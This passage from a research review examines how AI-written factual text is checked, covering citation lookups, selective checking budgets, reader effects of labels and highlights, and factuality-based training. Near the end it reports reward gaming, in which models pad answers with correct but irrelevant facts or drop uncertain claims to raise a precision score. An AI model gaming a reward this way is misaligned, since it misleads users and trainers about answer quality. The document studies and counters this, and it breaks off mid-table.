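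To check a quotation, software can ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, then search the source for the exact words. Obeso and colleagues used this kind of match to check their own labeller, which occasionally reported an error in a sentence that the original answer didn't contain, such as one about Accel Partners investing $5 million in Facebook. They discarded every label whose text did not match the answer word for word.

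In the broadcasters' audit, text matching would have caught Perplexity's rewording of "savage pay cuts". It would have missed ChatGPT's attribution of a minister's words to President Zelensky, because those words were in the cited article. To catch such misattributions, the software must also check that the speaker's name appears near the matching passage. Quotations that were translated or taken from untranscribed interviews won't match.

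The most reliable way to check a citation is to look up its identifier. Many academic articles have a DOI, a permanent code registered with the article's title, authors, journal and year. Software can retrieve these details and compare them with the reference. This catches made-up codes and real codes attached to the wrong article. Comparing the authors and year also catches errors that a title search such as GhostCite's would miss. Without an identifier, the software has to search by title.

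After either lookup, a person or a language model still has to compare the sentence with the relevant passage of the article.

### Why a real citation may not support its sentence

Researchers call it a quotation error when a sentence misreports the source it cites, even if it doesn't quote the source directly. These errors appear to be common in published research. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, cite one survey that found them in 25% of 250 citations in leading science journals and another that found them in nearly 20% of 3,347 citations in psychology. In the conference papers that GhostCite examined, only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid. The fields differ, but the gap is so large that a lookup alone probably misses most of the bad citations in published papers.

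Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a source supports a sentence, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to do either. The best model had a macro F1 of 87.4% on SciFact, a dataset that pairs single scientific claims with abstracts, but no method did better than 53.2% on 222 real citations from journals.

Even that figure overstates the methods' performance, because most of the real citations were accurate and the models were fairly good at recognising those. The label that matters most to an editor looking for errors is "contradicts", which covered sentences that were partly or wholly unsupported. The highest F1 for that label was 29.4%.

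Real citations are probably harder to check because one sentence can combine several findings, and the evidence may be anywhere in a long paper. Qwen-Plus did no better with more text, scoring 38.1% with the abstract and ten selected sentences and 35.1% with the whole paper.

The mistakes on SciFact show several ways in which a source can be real and relevant but still not support the claim:

- **The figures are missing.** A claim said that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months. The abstract was about sudden infant death but mentioned neither figure.
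- **The source measures something else.** A claim said that Nigerians were the largest group of US physicians trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The abstract said only that their number had increased the most.
- **The finding is the opposite.** A claim said that a deficiency in the liver's recycling of cell parts increases vulnerability to insulin resistance. The abstract contradicted it.

In the first and third cases, a small Qwen model answered "supports" because the claim and the abstract shared a topic. It gave that answer for 87% of all SciFact claims. After training on labelled examples, it got both cases right. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped much less and made some models' results worse.

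### Credentials, causes and summaries

Credentials are difficult to verify by checking one entity at a time. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a person "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The person and the academy can both be real even if the election never happened. Their labeller sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but the comparison of entity types has no category for credentials, so the similar accuracy for names and dates may not extend to them. A better check is to look for a source that lists the person and the honour together, such as the academy's list of members.

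Causal claims are hard to check automatically even when the right source is available. The claim about insulin resistance shares most of its important words with the abstract that contradicts it and gets only the direction of the effect wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate score for causal claims. Even a perfect score would measure only agreement with the paper. Judging whether the paper's evidence establishes the cause usually takes someone who understands the study's design.

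Summaries can always be checked against their source, but many of their errors involve no wrong name or number. Belikova and Rykov describe FRANK, a classification of summary errors that includes wrong actions and circumstances, pronouns that refer to the wrong person, and false connections between sentences. TofuEval, a scheme for summaries of conversations, adds opinions stated as facts and changes of tense or certainty. Suppose a council member said that the county "might" ban winter manure spreading and the summary says it "will". Searching the transcript for the summary's names and numbers would find them all, so the verifier has to compare the meaning of the whole sentence with the passage it came from.

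### Why scores from different benchmarks can't rank claim types

The scores for numbers (a weighted F1 of 65%), names and dates (an AUC of 0.90) and citations (a macro F1 of 87%) are not directly comparable because they use different measures. The choice of measure alone can change a score considerably. For example, the QuanTemp verifier had a weighted F1 of 64.9% and a macro F1 of 57.1% on the same answers.

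Belikova and Rykov show how much scores for detecting false text can depend on the scoring method. They used 154 model answers in which several people had highlighted the false parts, and scored each person's highlights against those of the others. The average score was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when they required identical boundaries. In another illustration, the same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the measure used and on whether the reference marked characters, words, entities or sentences.

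Benchmarks differ in where their errors come from. Some use mistakes that models made naturally, some provoke mistakes by withholding information, and some plant errors. Planted errors may be easier to find, so a claim type tested with them could look safer than one tested with natural mistakes.

A fair comparison of claim types would use one verifier, one set of documents and one method of finding errors. It would also report recall and false alarm rates separately, since an editor can't calculate the value of a check from an F1 score. Obeso and colleagues' comparison of entity types comes closest, and it found little difference between them. QuanTemp uses the same verifier and measure for every category, but the proportion of false claims varies by category, which makes the scores hard to compare.

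### When to repeat a check and when to replace it

An editor who wants to check a claim type more thoroughly can repeat the same check or use a different one. In a made-up example, a web search catches 60 of 100 wrong numbers. It misses 30 because the correct figures are in a table that isn't online, and 10 because the verifier misreads a page. A second search would catch about nine of those 10, and a third would catch about one more. More searches wouldn't catch the other 30, but checking the table would.

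Repeating a check can also add false alarms. If each run independently flagged 15.8% of correct claims, and the editor acted on a flag from either run, two runs would flag 29% of them.

Asking a model to check its own text is too weak a check to be worth repeating. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the models for this task barely helped.

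More attempts help when the evidence is available and the error is a slip in reasoning, as with the Kenyan remittances, but even there the benefit depended on a separately trained model to choose among the attempts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar on reasoning problems in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*. Reducing each solution to its most important claims and having the model look for a flaw in each one generally beat generating more solutions and taking a vote, for the same amount of computing. They didn't test factual text, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

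A specialised verifier is another option. In QuanTemp, a verifier trained only on numerical claims had a weighted F1 of 69.8% with gold evidence, compared with 66.7% for one also trained on other kinds of claims.

For other claim types, checking a different source is often better than repeating the same check. A second lookup of a real article will return the same record as the first, so an editor's extra time is better spent reading the cited passage. For a quotation, that time is better spent checking the recording, and for a doctorate, the university's register.

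## Experiments that spend a checking budget unequally

In theory, an editor on a limited budget avoids more harm by checking some claims more thoroughly than others. Experiments can test this by running selective and uniform checking on the same material and recording how much effort each takes. Most published experiments use code, mathematics or financial questions. They choose what to check by the model's uncertainty or by features of the question, rarely by claim type.

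### Three levels of checking for financial answers

Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, used FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions about company reports. A model answers each question, and a small program called a router then picks one of three levels of checking:

- Low: accept the answer unchecked.
- Mid: have the model look for obvious slips, such as a wrongly copied value, and keep the answer unless the correction is clear.
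- High: have the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer, run the calculation on a calculator and compare the results.

To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on 6,251 questions. For each question, the best level was the one with the highest value of:

> (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × token cost

Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus λ for each unit of tokens used. Suppose the low level uses 1 unit, mid 2 and high 5. If only the high level gives the right answer, it scores 1 − 5λ against −λ for the low level, so it is the better choice when λ is below 0.25. If no level gives the right answer, the low level is best because it uses the fewest tokens, so the most thorough check isn't always the best choice for the hardest questions.

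The router uses only information available before any check:

- From the question, it takes the length, the count of numbers and time periods, and the presence of words about percentages, money, comparisons, ratios, margins or calculations.
- From the report, it takes the length, the size of the table and the density of numbers.
- From the answer, it takes the form (a number or yes/no), the unit and the model's stated confidence.
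- It also looks for warning signs, such as a percentage question answered in another unit, or a formula with no inputs listed.

Jenq and Shen tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three Qwen models, training routers at 26 values of λ for each. On 1,147 test questions, the routers for all six models gave better accuracy for a given number of tokens than applying one level to every question. The routers generally beat the mid level and came close to the accuracy of the high level while using fewer tokens. In some settings they matched or beat the high level, possibly because the high level had changed answers that were already right. Jenq and Shen plot accuracy and token use as curves and state no overall saving, so the paper is better evidence that routing helps than of how much it helps.

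Nearly all the questions ask for a figure or a calculation, so the experiment mostly tiers effort within a single claim type. However, some of the features distinguish between kinds of number, such as ratios and amounts copied from a table. A simple decision tree was the weakest of the four routers, which suggests that a rule like "check every ratio thoroughly" would miss some of the benefit.

### When checking everything does harm

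*Think Again or Think Longer?* adds a third option to the comparison: letting the model make a longer first attempt. The model, Qwen3-4B, checks an answer by devising at least two tests, such as substituting the answer back into the problem. A separate program predicts which answers a check would correct.

| Problems | Method | Answers checked | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
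| GSM8K | No checks | 0% | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| GSM8K | Check everything | 100% | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K | Check selected answers | 3.0% | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 0% | 94.5% | 1,157 |
| MATH500 | No checks | 0% | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| MATH500 | Check everything | 100% | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| MATH500 | Check selected answers | 48.2% | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| MATH500 | Longer first attempt | 0% | 76.0% | 5,124 |

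On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 arithmetic word problems, selective checking got 14 more answers right than checking everything, a difference of 1.06 percentage points. Checking helped with the 38 attempts in which the model had run out of tokens before finishing, raising the number correct from 6 to 20. But among the 1,281 finished attempts, checking everything lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, a loss of about 14 answers that cancelled the gain.

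The selective method kept the gain without the loss. But its most useful signal was probably that an answer had been cut off, and a finished biography has no such signal.

Doubling the token limit for the first attempt worked about as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens, including 28% fewer on the harder MATH500 problems. The equivalent for factual text might be to let the model search before it writes, which would be worth trying before building a tiering system. On a third test, which used commonsense questions, checking everything cut accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% and more than doubled token use.

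A check can also fail because its budget is too small. In *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), a system that plans, searches and verifies got 0.1% of questions right with 1,000 tokens per question, compared with 18% for a single model, because planning used up its tokens. With 1,500 tokens, the system got 24% right, compared with 20.6% for the single model. Spreading a small budget evenly over every claim could therefore leave each check too weak to be useful.

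### One threshold or several

Yang's rule for choosing which answers to check divides each answer's uncertainty score by its checking cost. The score comes from the probabilities the model gave to its words. With a 10% budget, the single-threshold version checks an answer if its ratio is in the top 10% of those seen so far. The grouped version sorts answers into four cost bands and applies the same test within each, so it checks a similar share of the answers in every band.

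The table gives the hit rate, the percentage of checked answers that were wrong. The last column shows the change from one threshold to four when the budget is 50%.

| Task and model | Random checks | One threshold | Four thresholds | Change | Change at 50% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 3 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 88.2 | +17.0 | +5.3 |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3 | 51.1 | 59.2 | +8.1 | +3.4 |
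| Code, Qwen3 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 67.1 | +3.4 | +4.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 | 60.5 | 84.8 | 79.9 | −4.9 | +3.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 | 24.2 | 52.4 | 32.2 | −20.2 | +2.0 |

Dividing by checking effort makes the single threshold favour answers that take less effort to check. On Qwen3's code with a 20% budget, the single threshold selected for checking 31% of the programs in the lowest-effort band, where 42% were wrong, and 15% of those in the highest-effort band, where 71% were wrong. Separate thresholds selected about 19% of each band.

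On mathematics with Qwen3, the single threshold already found errors at more than twice the rate of random checking. Giving every band an equal share of the checks probably took some away from the highest-ranked answers.

A higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors found. If the four bands are equal in size, the published rates for Qwen3's code imply that using one threshold led to about 107 checks, which found 64 errors in 500 programs. Using four thresholds led to about 101 checks, which also found 64 errors, but more of those checks were in the expensive bands, so an editor paying by the hour might have gained nothing.

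Yang also proposes a test for when to use groups. It takes a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong, and adopts separate thresholds only if three conditions hold:

1. Separate thresholds have at least as high a hit rate on the sample as a single one.
2. The uncertainty score is better at picking out errors in some groups than in others. Specifically, the correlation between score and error has a variance of at least 0.002 across the groups.
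3. The highest and lowest group error rates differ by at least 3 percentage points.

With a 10% budget, the test kept the single threshold for Qwen3 on mathematics, which avoided the large loss. For Llama 3 on code, it kept most of the gain, with a hit rate of 82.6%, compared with 84.7% for always using groups and 68.9% for never using them. With a 50% budget, the test was too conservative for Llama 3 on mathematics and captured only about a third of the available gain.

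The choice of groups matters too. On Qwen3's code, random groups did slightly worse than no groups (59.0% versus 60.4%), while cost bands reached 64.4%. Using more groups can also lower the hit rate. On mathematics with Qwen3 and a 10% budget, it fell from 52.9% with one group to 42.7% with two, 32.3% with four and 26.0% with eight. An editor with twenty claim types should probably merge them into a few tiers.

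Yang's groups are cost bands, so the study can't show whether claim types would pass the test. Claim types would probably meet the third condition, since GPT-4o's error rates for dates and places differed by 21 points in FactNet. They are less certain to meet the second, because the probe Obeso and colleagues built to detect wrong names and dates worked about equally well on every common entity type.

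### Searching only when the model is unsure

The experiments closest to ordinary fact-checking vary how many searches a program runs for each claim. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a model gives a verdict on an atomic claim if it is confident and otherwise writes a search query. After each search the model chooses again, up to a fixed limit. SAFE, the earlier method, runs a set number of searches for every claim.

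The table compares methods using GPT-4o-mini on 559 claims, of which 183 were false. The counts are calculated from the recall that Xie and colleagues report for each of three datasets.

| Method | Total cost | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No searches | $0.11 | 81 | 52 |
| Search when unsure (FIRE) | $0.34 | 99 | 48 |
| Set number of searches (SAFE) | $3.36 | 111 | 75 |
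| Several queries written at once (FacTool) | $5.16 | 149 | 164 |

Searching when unsure was clearly worthwhile, since it cost only 23 cents more than not searching and caught about 17 more false claims. SAFE then caught 12 more for another $3.02, or about 25 cents each. Most publishers would pay that to avoid an error. But SAFE also wrongly flagged about 27 more true claims, so whether to use it depends mainly on what it costs to clear a false alarm.

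FIRE ignores claim type and relies on the model's confidence, so a confident mistake gets no search. Nearly all the errors that SAFE caught and FIRE missed were in one dataset, where FIRE caught 59% of false claims and SAFE 79%. Xie and colleagues suggest that this dataset contains more rare facts than the others. When they forced at least one search per claim on a separate set of 631 claims, the search bill rose from $0.44 to $0.83. Recall rose from 74% to 78%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16% to 19%.

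Adding searches has brought less benefit. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, compared a single search per claim with methods that search again when the evidence looks incomplete. On 293 claims with a small collection of evidence, the methods that could search again made two to nine times as many model calls but were not consistently more accurate. In that collection, the program wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, although it already had all the evidence for 33 of them.

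With the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the methods made up the loss. The samples were too small to rule out gains of a few points. All the tests used one 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might make better use of extra searches. *AB-RAG* (2026) supports this possibility, since its method of searching more when confidence is low helped capable models but not a small one.

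### Making confidence scores reliable for each group

A confidence score is calibrated if claims with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A score can be calibrated on average and still be misleading for particular groups, as Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found with biographies. One of the methods they tested corrects the scores group by group. Here is an invented example with claim types as the groups:

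1. A model gives 200 claims a score of 0.8. Of the 100 dates, 60 are right, and of the 100 places, 90 are right. Ordinary calibration would change every score to 0.75, because 150 of the 200 claims are right.
2. The grouped method starts with the largest problem, measured by the size of the group times the squared gap between its score and its accuracy. Dates have the larger gap, so their score drops to 0.60.
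3. Groups can overlap. Suppose 50 of the dates concern obscure people and only 20 of those are right. The score for these drops again, to 0.40.
4. The method continues in the same way, raising places to 0.90 and the other 50 dates to 0.80, and stops when corrections no longer help.

An editor with time for 50 checks could now pick the 50 dates about obscure people and find 30 of the 50 errors. With every score at 0.75, the editor would have to choose at random and would find 12 or 13.

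Liu and Wu used biographies of 8,541 people written by two small models. One of their scores was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim. After ordinary calibration, the scores for Llama 2 were typically off by 1.5 percentage points overall but by 24 points in the worst of 77 groups. A regression that included the groups reduced the worst figure to 8 points, but it lowered the average squared error for individual claims only from 0.152 to 0.143. Better calibration within groups may therefore change the order of checking only slightly.

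The 77 groups are based on attributes of the person, such as sex, and on pairs of those attributes. Dates and job titles in the same biography belong to the same groups, so the experiment doesn't test claim type.

Conformal methods delete doubtful claims instead of sending them to a checker. They set a threshold so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, everything left in a biography is right. Liu and Wu found that the standard method met its target overall but missed it within groups by up to 10 points on average. Grouped versions of the method came closer.

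*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) requires its guarantee to hold for each group of prompt–claim pairs, so an editor could use claim types as the groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold vary with features of the input, which made results more reliable within subgroups.

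### What type adds to uncertainty

In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons between question type and model uncertainty. They trained programs to decide whether Llama 3.1 8B should search before answering a question. One program used only the type of question, such as a count, a comparison or a yes-or-no question. Others used the model's uncertainty about its words or the disagreement between several sampled answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, out of 500 in each dataset.

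| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Question type | Word uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 38.4 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 |

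Question type never outperformed either alternative, but it trailed by at most 2.8 points. It also took less computation, because it needed no extra model calls. Combining signals helped little. A program that used every available signal did worse than word uncertainty alone on four of the six datasets. Marina and colleagues conclude that the signals mostly substitute for one another. Type mattered more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, where uncertainty was less informative. These are types of question, though, so a difference between counting and comparison questions is weak evidence about claims such as dates and credentials.

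Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, studied uncertainty in 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. They labelled 18,785 short pieces of text, of which 15% were false. Numbers were wrong 36.2% of the time and proper nouns 30.9%, but people's names only 13.4%, probably because each prompt supplied the subject's name.

A basic score, calculated from how unlikely each word was, hardly distinguished true from false. At its best threshold, 18% of its flags were correct, compared with the 15% expected by chance. The best score, Focus, uses only keywords such as names. With Focus, 38% of flags were correct, and it caught 66% of the false pieces. Focus also adjusts for rare words and for doubtful words earlier in the text, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to filtering by word type.

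Focus missed few false names but flagged many correct ones, including the film title "A Bronx Tale". The type filter focused the check on the words most likely to be wrong, but the uncertainty score did poorly at separating wrong names from right ones. In such a case, type helps show where errors are common, but identifying which names are wrong requires a better signal.

The error rate also differed by position in the sentence, at 9% in the first six words and 36% in the last six. English sentences often end with a date or place, so position may explain some of the apparent effect of claim type.

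Even where uncertainty or disagreement predicts errors better, an editor still needs type to judge the likely harm and choose the check.

### Systems that sort by claim type

Some recent systems match the check to the type of claim. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, compares numbers with experiment logs, allowing for differences in units. It checks a citation by looking up the reference and using a model to judge whether the abstract supports the claim, and it checks a description of methods by measuring how much the text overlaps with the log. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks AI-written explanations of credit card choices, requires each type of claim to cite a specific type of evidence. For example, a claim that a card's fee is worth paying must cite a break-even calculation. Both systems check every type of claim but vary the method, much as magazines do.

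Other systems start with a cheap check and use a better one only if the first is inconclusive. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a source supports it, and a larger model judges the rest. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) applies this idea to numbers in papers written by AI agents. A free matching program and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same 52 numbers, of which 51 could be traced to the experiment's records. Claude by itself accepted 102, of which 91 could be traced. Requiring both to agree made acceptance more reliable, but it left almost half of the traceable numbers for a person to review.

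The closest thing to a test of tiers based on a visible category comes from programming. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared ways to choose which of a coding agent's steps to check. The agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when checks were limited to the closing phase, which covered 4% of steps, and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, which covered 21%. The difference in tasks solved is small, but the closing-phase approach needed far fewer checks.

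Similar proposals for factual text remain untested. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) suggests that publishers save money by checking citations for central conclusions, quantitative findings and other high-priority claims first. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues chose which claims to annotate by their importance to the report and an automatic estimate of risk, without considering claim type. No published experiment seems to have fixed a checking budget, assigned checks to factual claims by type and compared the errors caught with those caught by uniform checking.

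The results on code, mathematics and finance are an imperfect substitute for experiments on factual text. Each question in those experiments has one answer, and running a program's tests or comparing the answer with a key nearly always shows whether it is correct. A biography contains dozens of claims, the evidence may be missing, and the checker itself makes mistakes. The specific thresholds and percentages are therefore unlikely to transfer. The risk of damaging correct answers probably does transfer, since the programs that searched more in FIRE's comparison also wrongly flagged more true claims.

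## How readers and trained models respond to unequal checking

The formula for the value of a check treats error rates and harms as fixed, but unequal checking could change both. If readers can see that an editor checked some claims, they may trust the rest more, so an error there does more harm. If a developer uses the results of checks to train a model, the model may start making different claims, and the old error rates no longer apply. The first problem doesn't arise when an editor corrects a biography before publication without showing which claims were checked, and the second doesn't arise when a publisher never retrains its model.

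### The implied truth effect

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. The warnings lowered the average accuracy rating of the false headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they raised the rating of false headlines without a warning from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. This increase in the credibility of unmarked headlines is the implied truth effect, and it was about a third as large as the warnings' effect on the headlines that carried them.

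In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
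| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Trusting unlabelled headlines more can be perfectly rational. Let *t* be the probability that a headline is true before any check, and *c* the fraction of headlines that fact-checkers examine. If the checkers make no mistakes and label only false headlines, then:

> probability that an unlabelled headline is true = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*))

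With *t* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.75, as in the second experiment, the answer is 0.8, which matches the 16 of 20 unlabelled headlines that were true. The other four were false and got undeserved credit.

Tiering by claim type could make this inference wrong more often. Suppose an article has equal numbers of citations and statistics, 90% of each are right, and the editor checks every citation but no statistics. A reader who knows only that the editor checked half the claims would raise their confidence in an unmarked statistic from 90% to about 95%, when it should stay at 90%.

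The spillover can also outweigh the benefit of the warnings. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines would increase overall belief in false news. The threshold is the share of false headlines labelled at which the total drop in belief in labelled headlines equals the total rise for unlabelled ones. It is 32% when calculated from the second experiment and about 26% from the first. The true threshold may be lower, because readers who know that checks are rare should infer less from a missing label.

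### Labels on AI images and AI text

Researchers have since found similar effects with AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labelling three of those six lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Much of the extra trust may therefore have gone to real photographs, but the study was too small to settle this.

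*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same spillover from two experiments with 11,044 people in total. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes another experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

Most tests on AI text have put one label on a whole article or message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read policy arguments by an AI model, and telling them who or what had written the text made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label lowered an article's perceived accuracy among UK adults. Because both experiments labelled the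 whole text, they can't show whether marking one claim makes nearby claims more credible.

### Reviewing text with doubtful parts highlighted

Experiments on highlighting are closer to unequal checking, because reviewers see marked and unmarked passages in the same text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates a model's uncertainty about each part of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts. This risk is greatest for a model's confident mistakes, because they go unmarked.

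In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested highlights with professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. The other three groups each saw one kind of highlight, based on the translation model's uncertainty, a program trained to spot errors, or changes that earlier translators had made. Each group had three translators per language.

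The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the text, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. But most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

The effect on unmarked text differed by language. These percentages, calculated from the published edit rates, compare how much of the same unhighlighted text each group changed:

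| Language | Translators with highlights | Translators without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8–14% | 3–4% |
| Dutch | 6–8% | 11–12% |

The Dutch figures are consistent with highlights drawing attention away from the unhighlighted text, while the Italian figures show the opposite pattern. With only three translators in each group, personal habits could explain much of the difference. An edit also isn't necessarily a correction, so the table doesn't show how many errors the translators missed.

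Highlights can also make people more willing to accept an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A control group saw no uncertainty information, and three other groups saw one of these:

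- **Highlighted words:** a darker red background meant that the model had given the word a lower probability.
- **Scored arguments:** a diagram gave an uncertainty score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- **One score:** a bar showed the model's uncertainty about the whole answer.

People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the control group. Their agreement was about six percentage points higher on both right and wrong answers, so their accuracy was almost the same (64.8%, compared with 65.7% in the control group). If most of the AI's answers had been right, the same increase in agreement would have improved accuracy, but people would still have accepted more of its mistakes.

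Participants who saw scored arguments checked outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. None of the three displays significantly improved accuracy, perhaps because models are often confident when they are wrong.

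Highlighting support for an answer carries a similar risk. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts behind a model's reasoning helped people check its answers faster, but also made people more likely to accept those answers. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) showed people factuality scores for parts of a model's answer. The scores lowered trust among people who had first thought the answer accurate and raised it among those who had doubted it. The experiment measured trust and how easy people found it to check the answer, but not how many errors they caught.

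Another option is to tell reviewers which types of error to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewing a model's answers about scholarly papers almost never noticed invented citation details at first. One expert spotted some by chance, because they involved the expert's own name. When given a list of error types, five experts found invented details, though practice may have helped too, since they had already done one round of reviewing. Still, a list of claim types seems useful to a human reviewer, and unlike a highlight, it doesn't imply that any sentence is safe.

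### Showing readers what nobody checked

The best evidence for disclosure comes from the third group in the headline-sharing experiment. In that group, "TRUE" labels identified the headlines that had passed a check, so a missing label meant only that nobody had checked the headline, and the implied truth effect disappeared. The share of participants who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

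People were less willing to share unlabelled headlines when other headlines had labels than when none did. For true unlabelled headlines, willingness to share fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. A publisher that marks its checked claims should therefore expect readers to doubt some correct claims in the lowest tier. That doubt seems reasonable for a drug dose, but it could be a nuisance in an article with hundreds of harmless descriptions.

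*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect survives an explanation of the labelling policy. However, Pennycook and colleagues told the "FALSE"-only group that both unchecked and confirmed headlines would have no label, so people who then trusted unlabelled headlines more had understood the policy correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that disclosure is ineffective. A clearer policy would give unchecked claims their own label.

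In model-written text, such a mark could also show what was checked. A citation might carry the note "article exists; finding not checked", since a reader could otherwise take a successful lookup as proof that the article supports the sentence. No published experiment seems to have tested such marks on individual claims in AI text.

Publishers could also show the evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking a model's answers against a document: the whole document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation written by a model. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient, but explanations led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may be better for complex ones.

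### Training a model against a checker

Developers can build a checker into training. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is factual precision, the fraction of an answer's claims that the checker finds support for. One supported claim out of one gives the same precision as 50 out of 50, so a model can raise its score by leaving out uncertain claims.

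Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found another way for a model to exploit such a score. In one of their early experiments, a model gave a precise and detailed but mostly useless answer when asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

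Their reward therefore has three parts. If an answer makes *T* claims and the checker finds support for *F* of them, then:

> reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if the answer is better than the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third discourages irrelevant facts by having a language model compare the answer with one from the model before training. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

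Suppose one answer makes nine claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. On precision alone, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one 0.78. With λ at 0.1, the scores become 1.13 and 1.16, so the long answer scores higher despite its ten unsupported claims.

The table gives average results on six sets of questions for a small Llama model trained with different rewards. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

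| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
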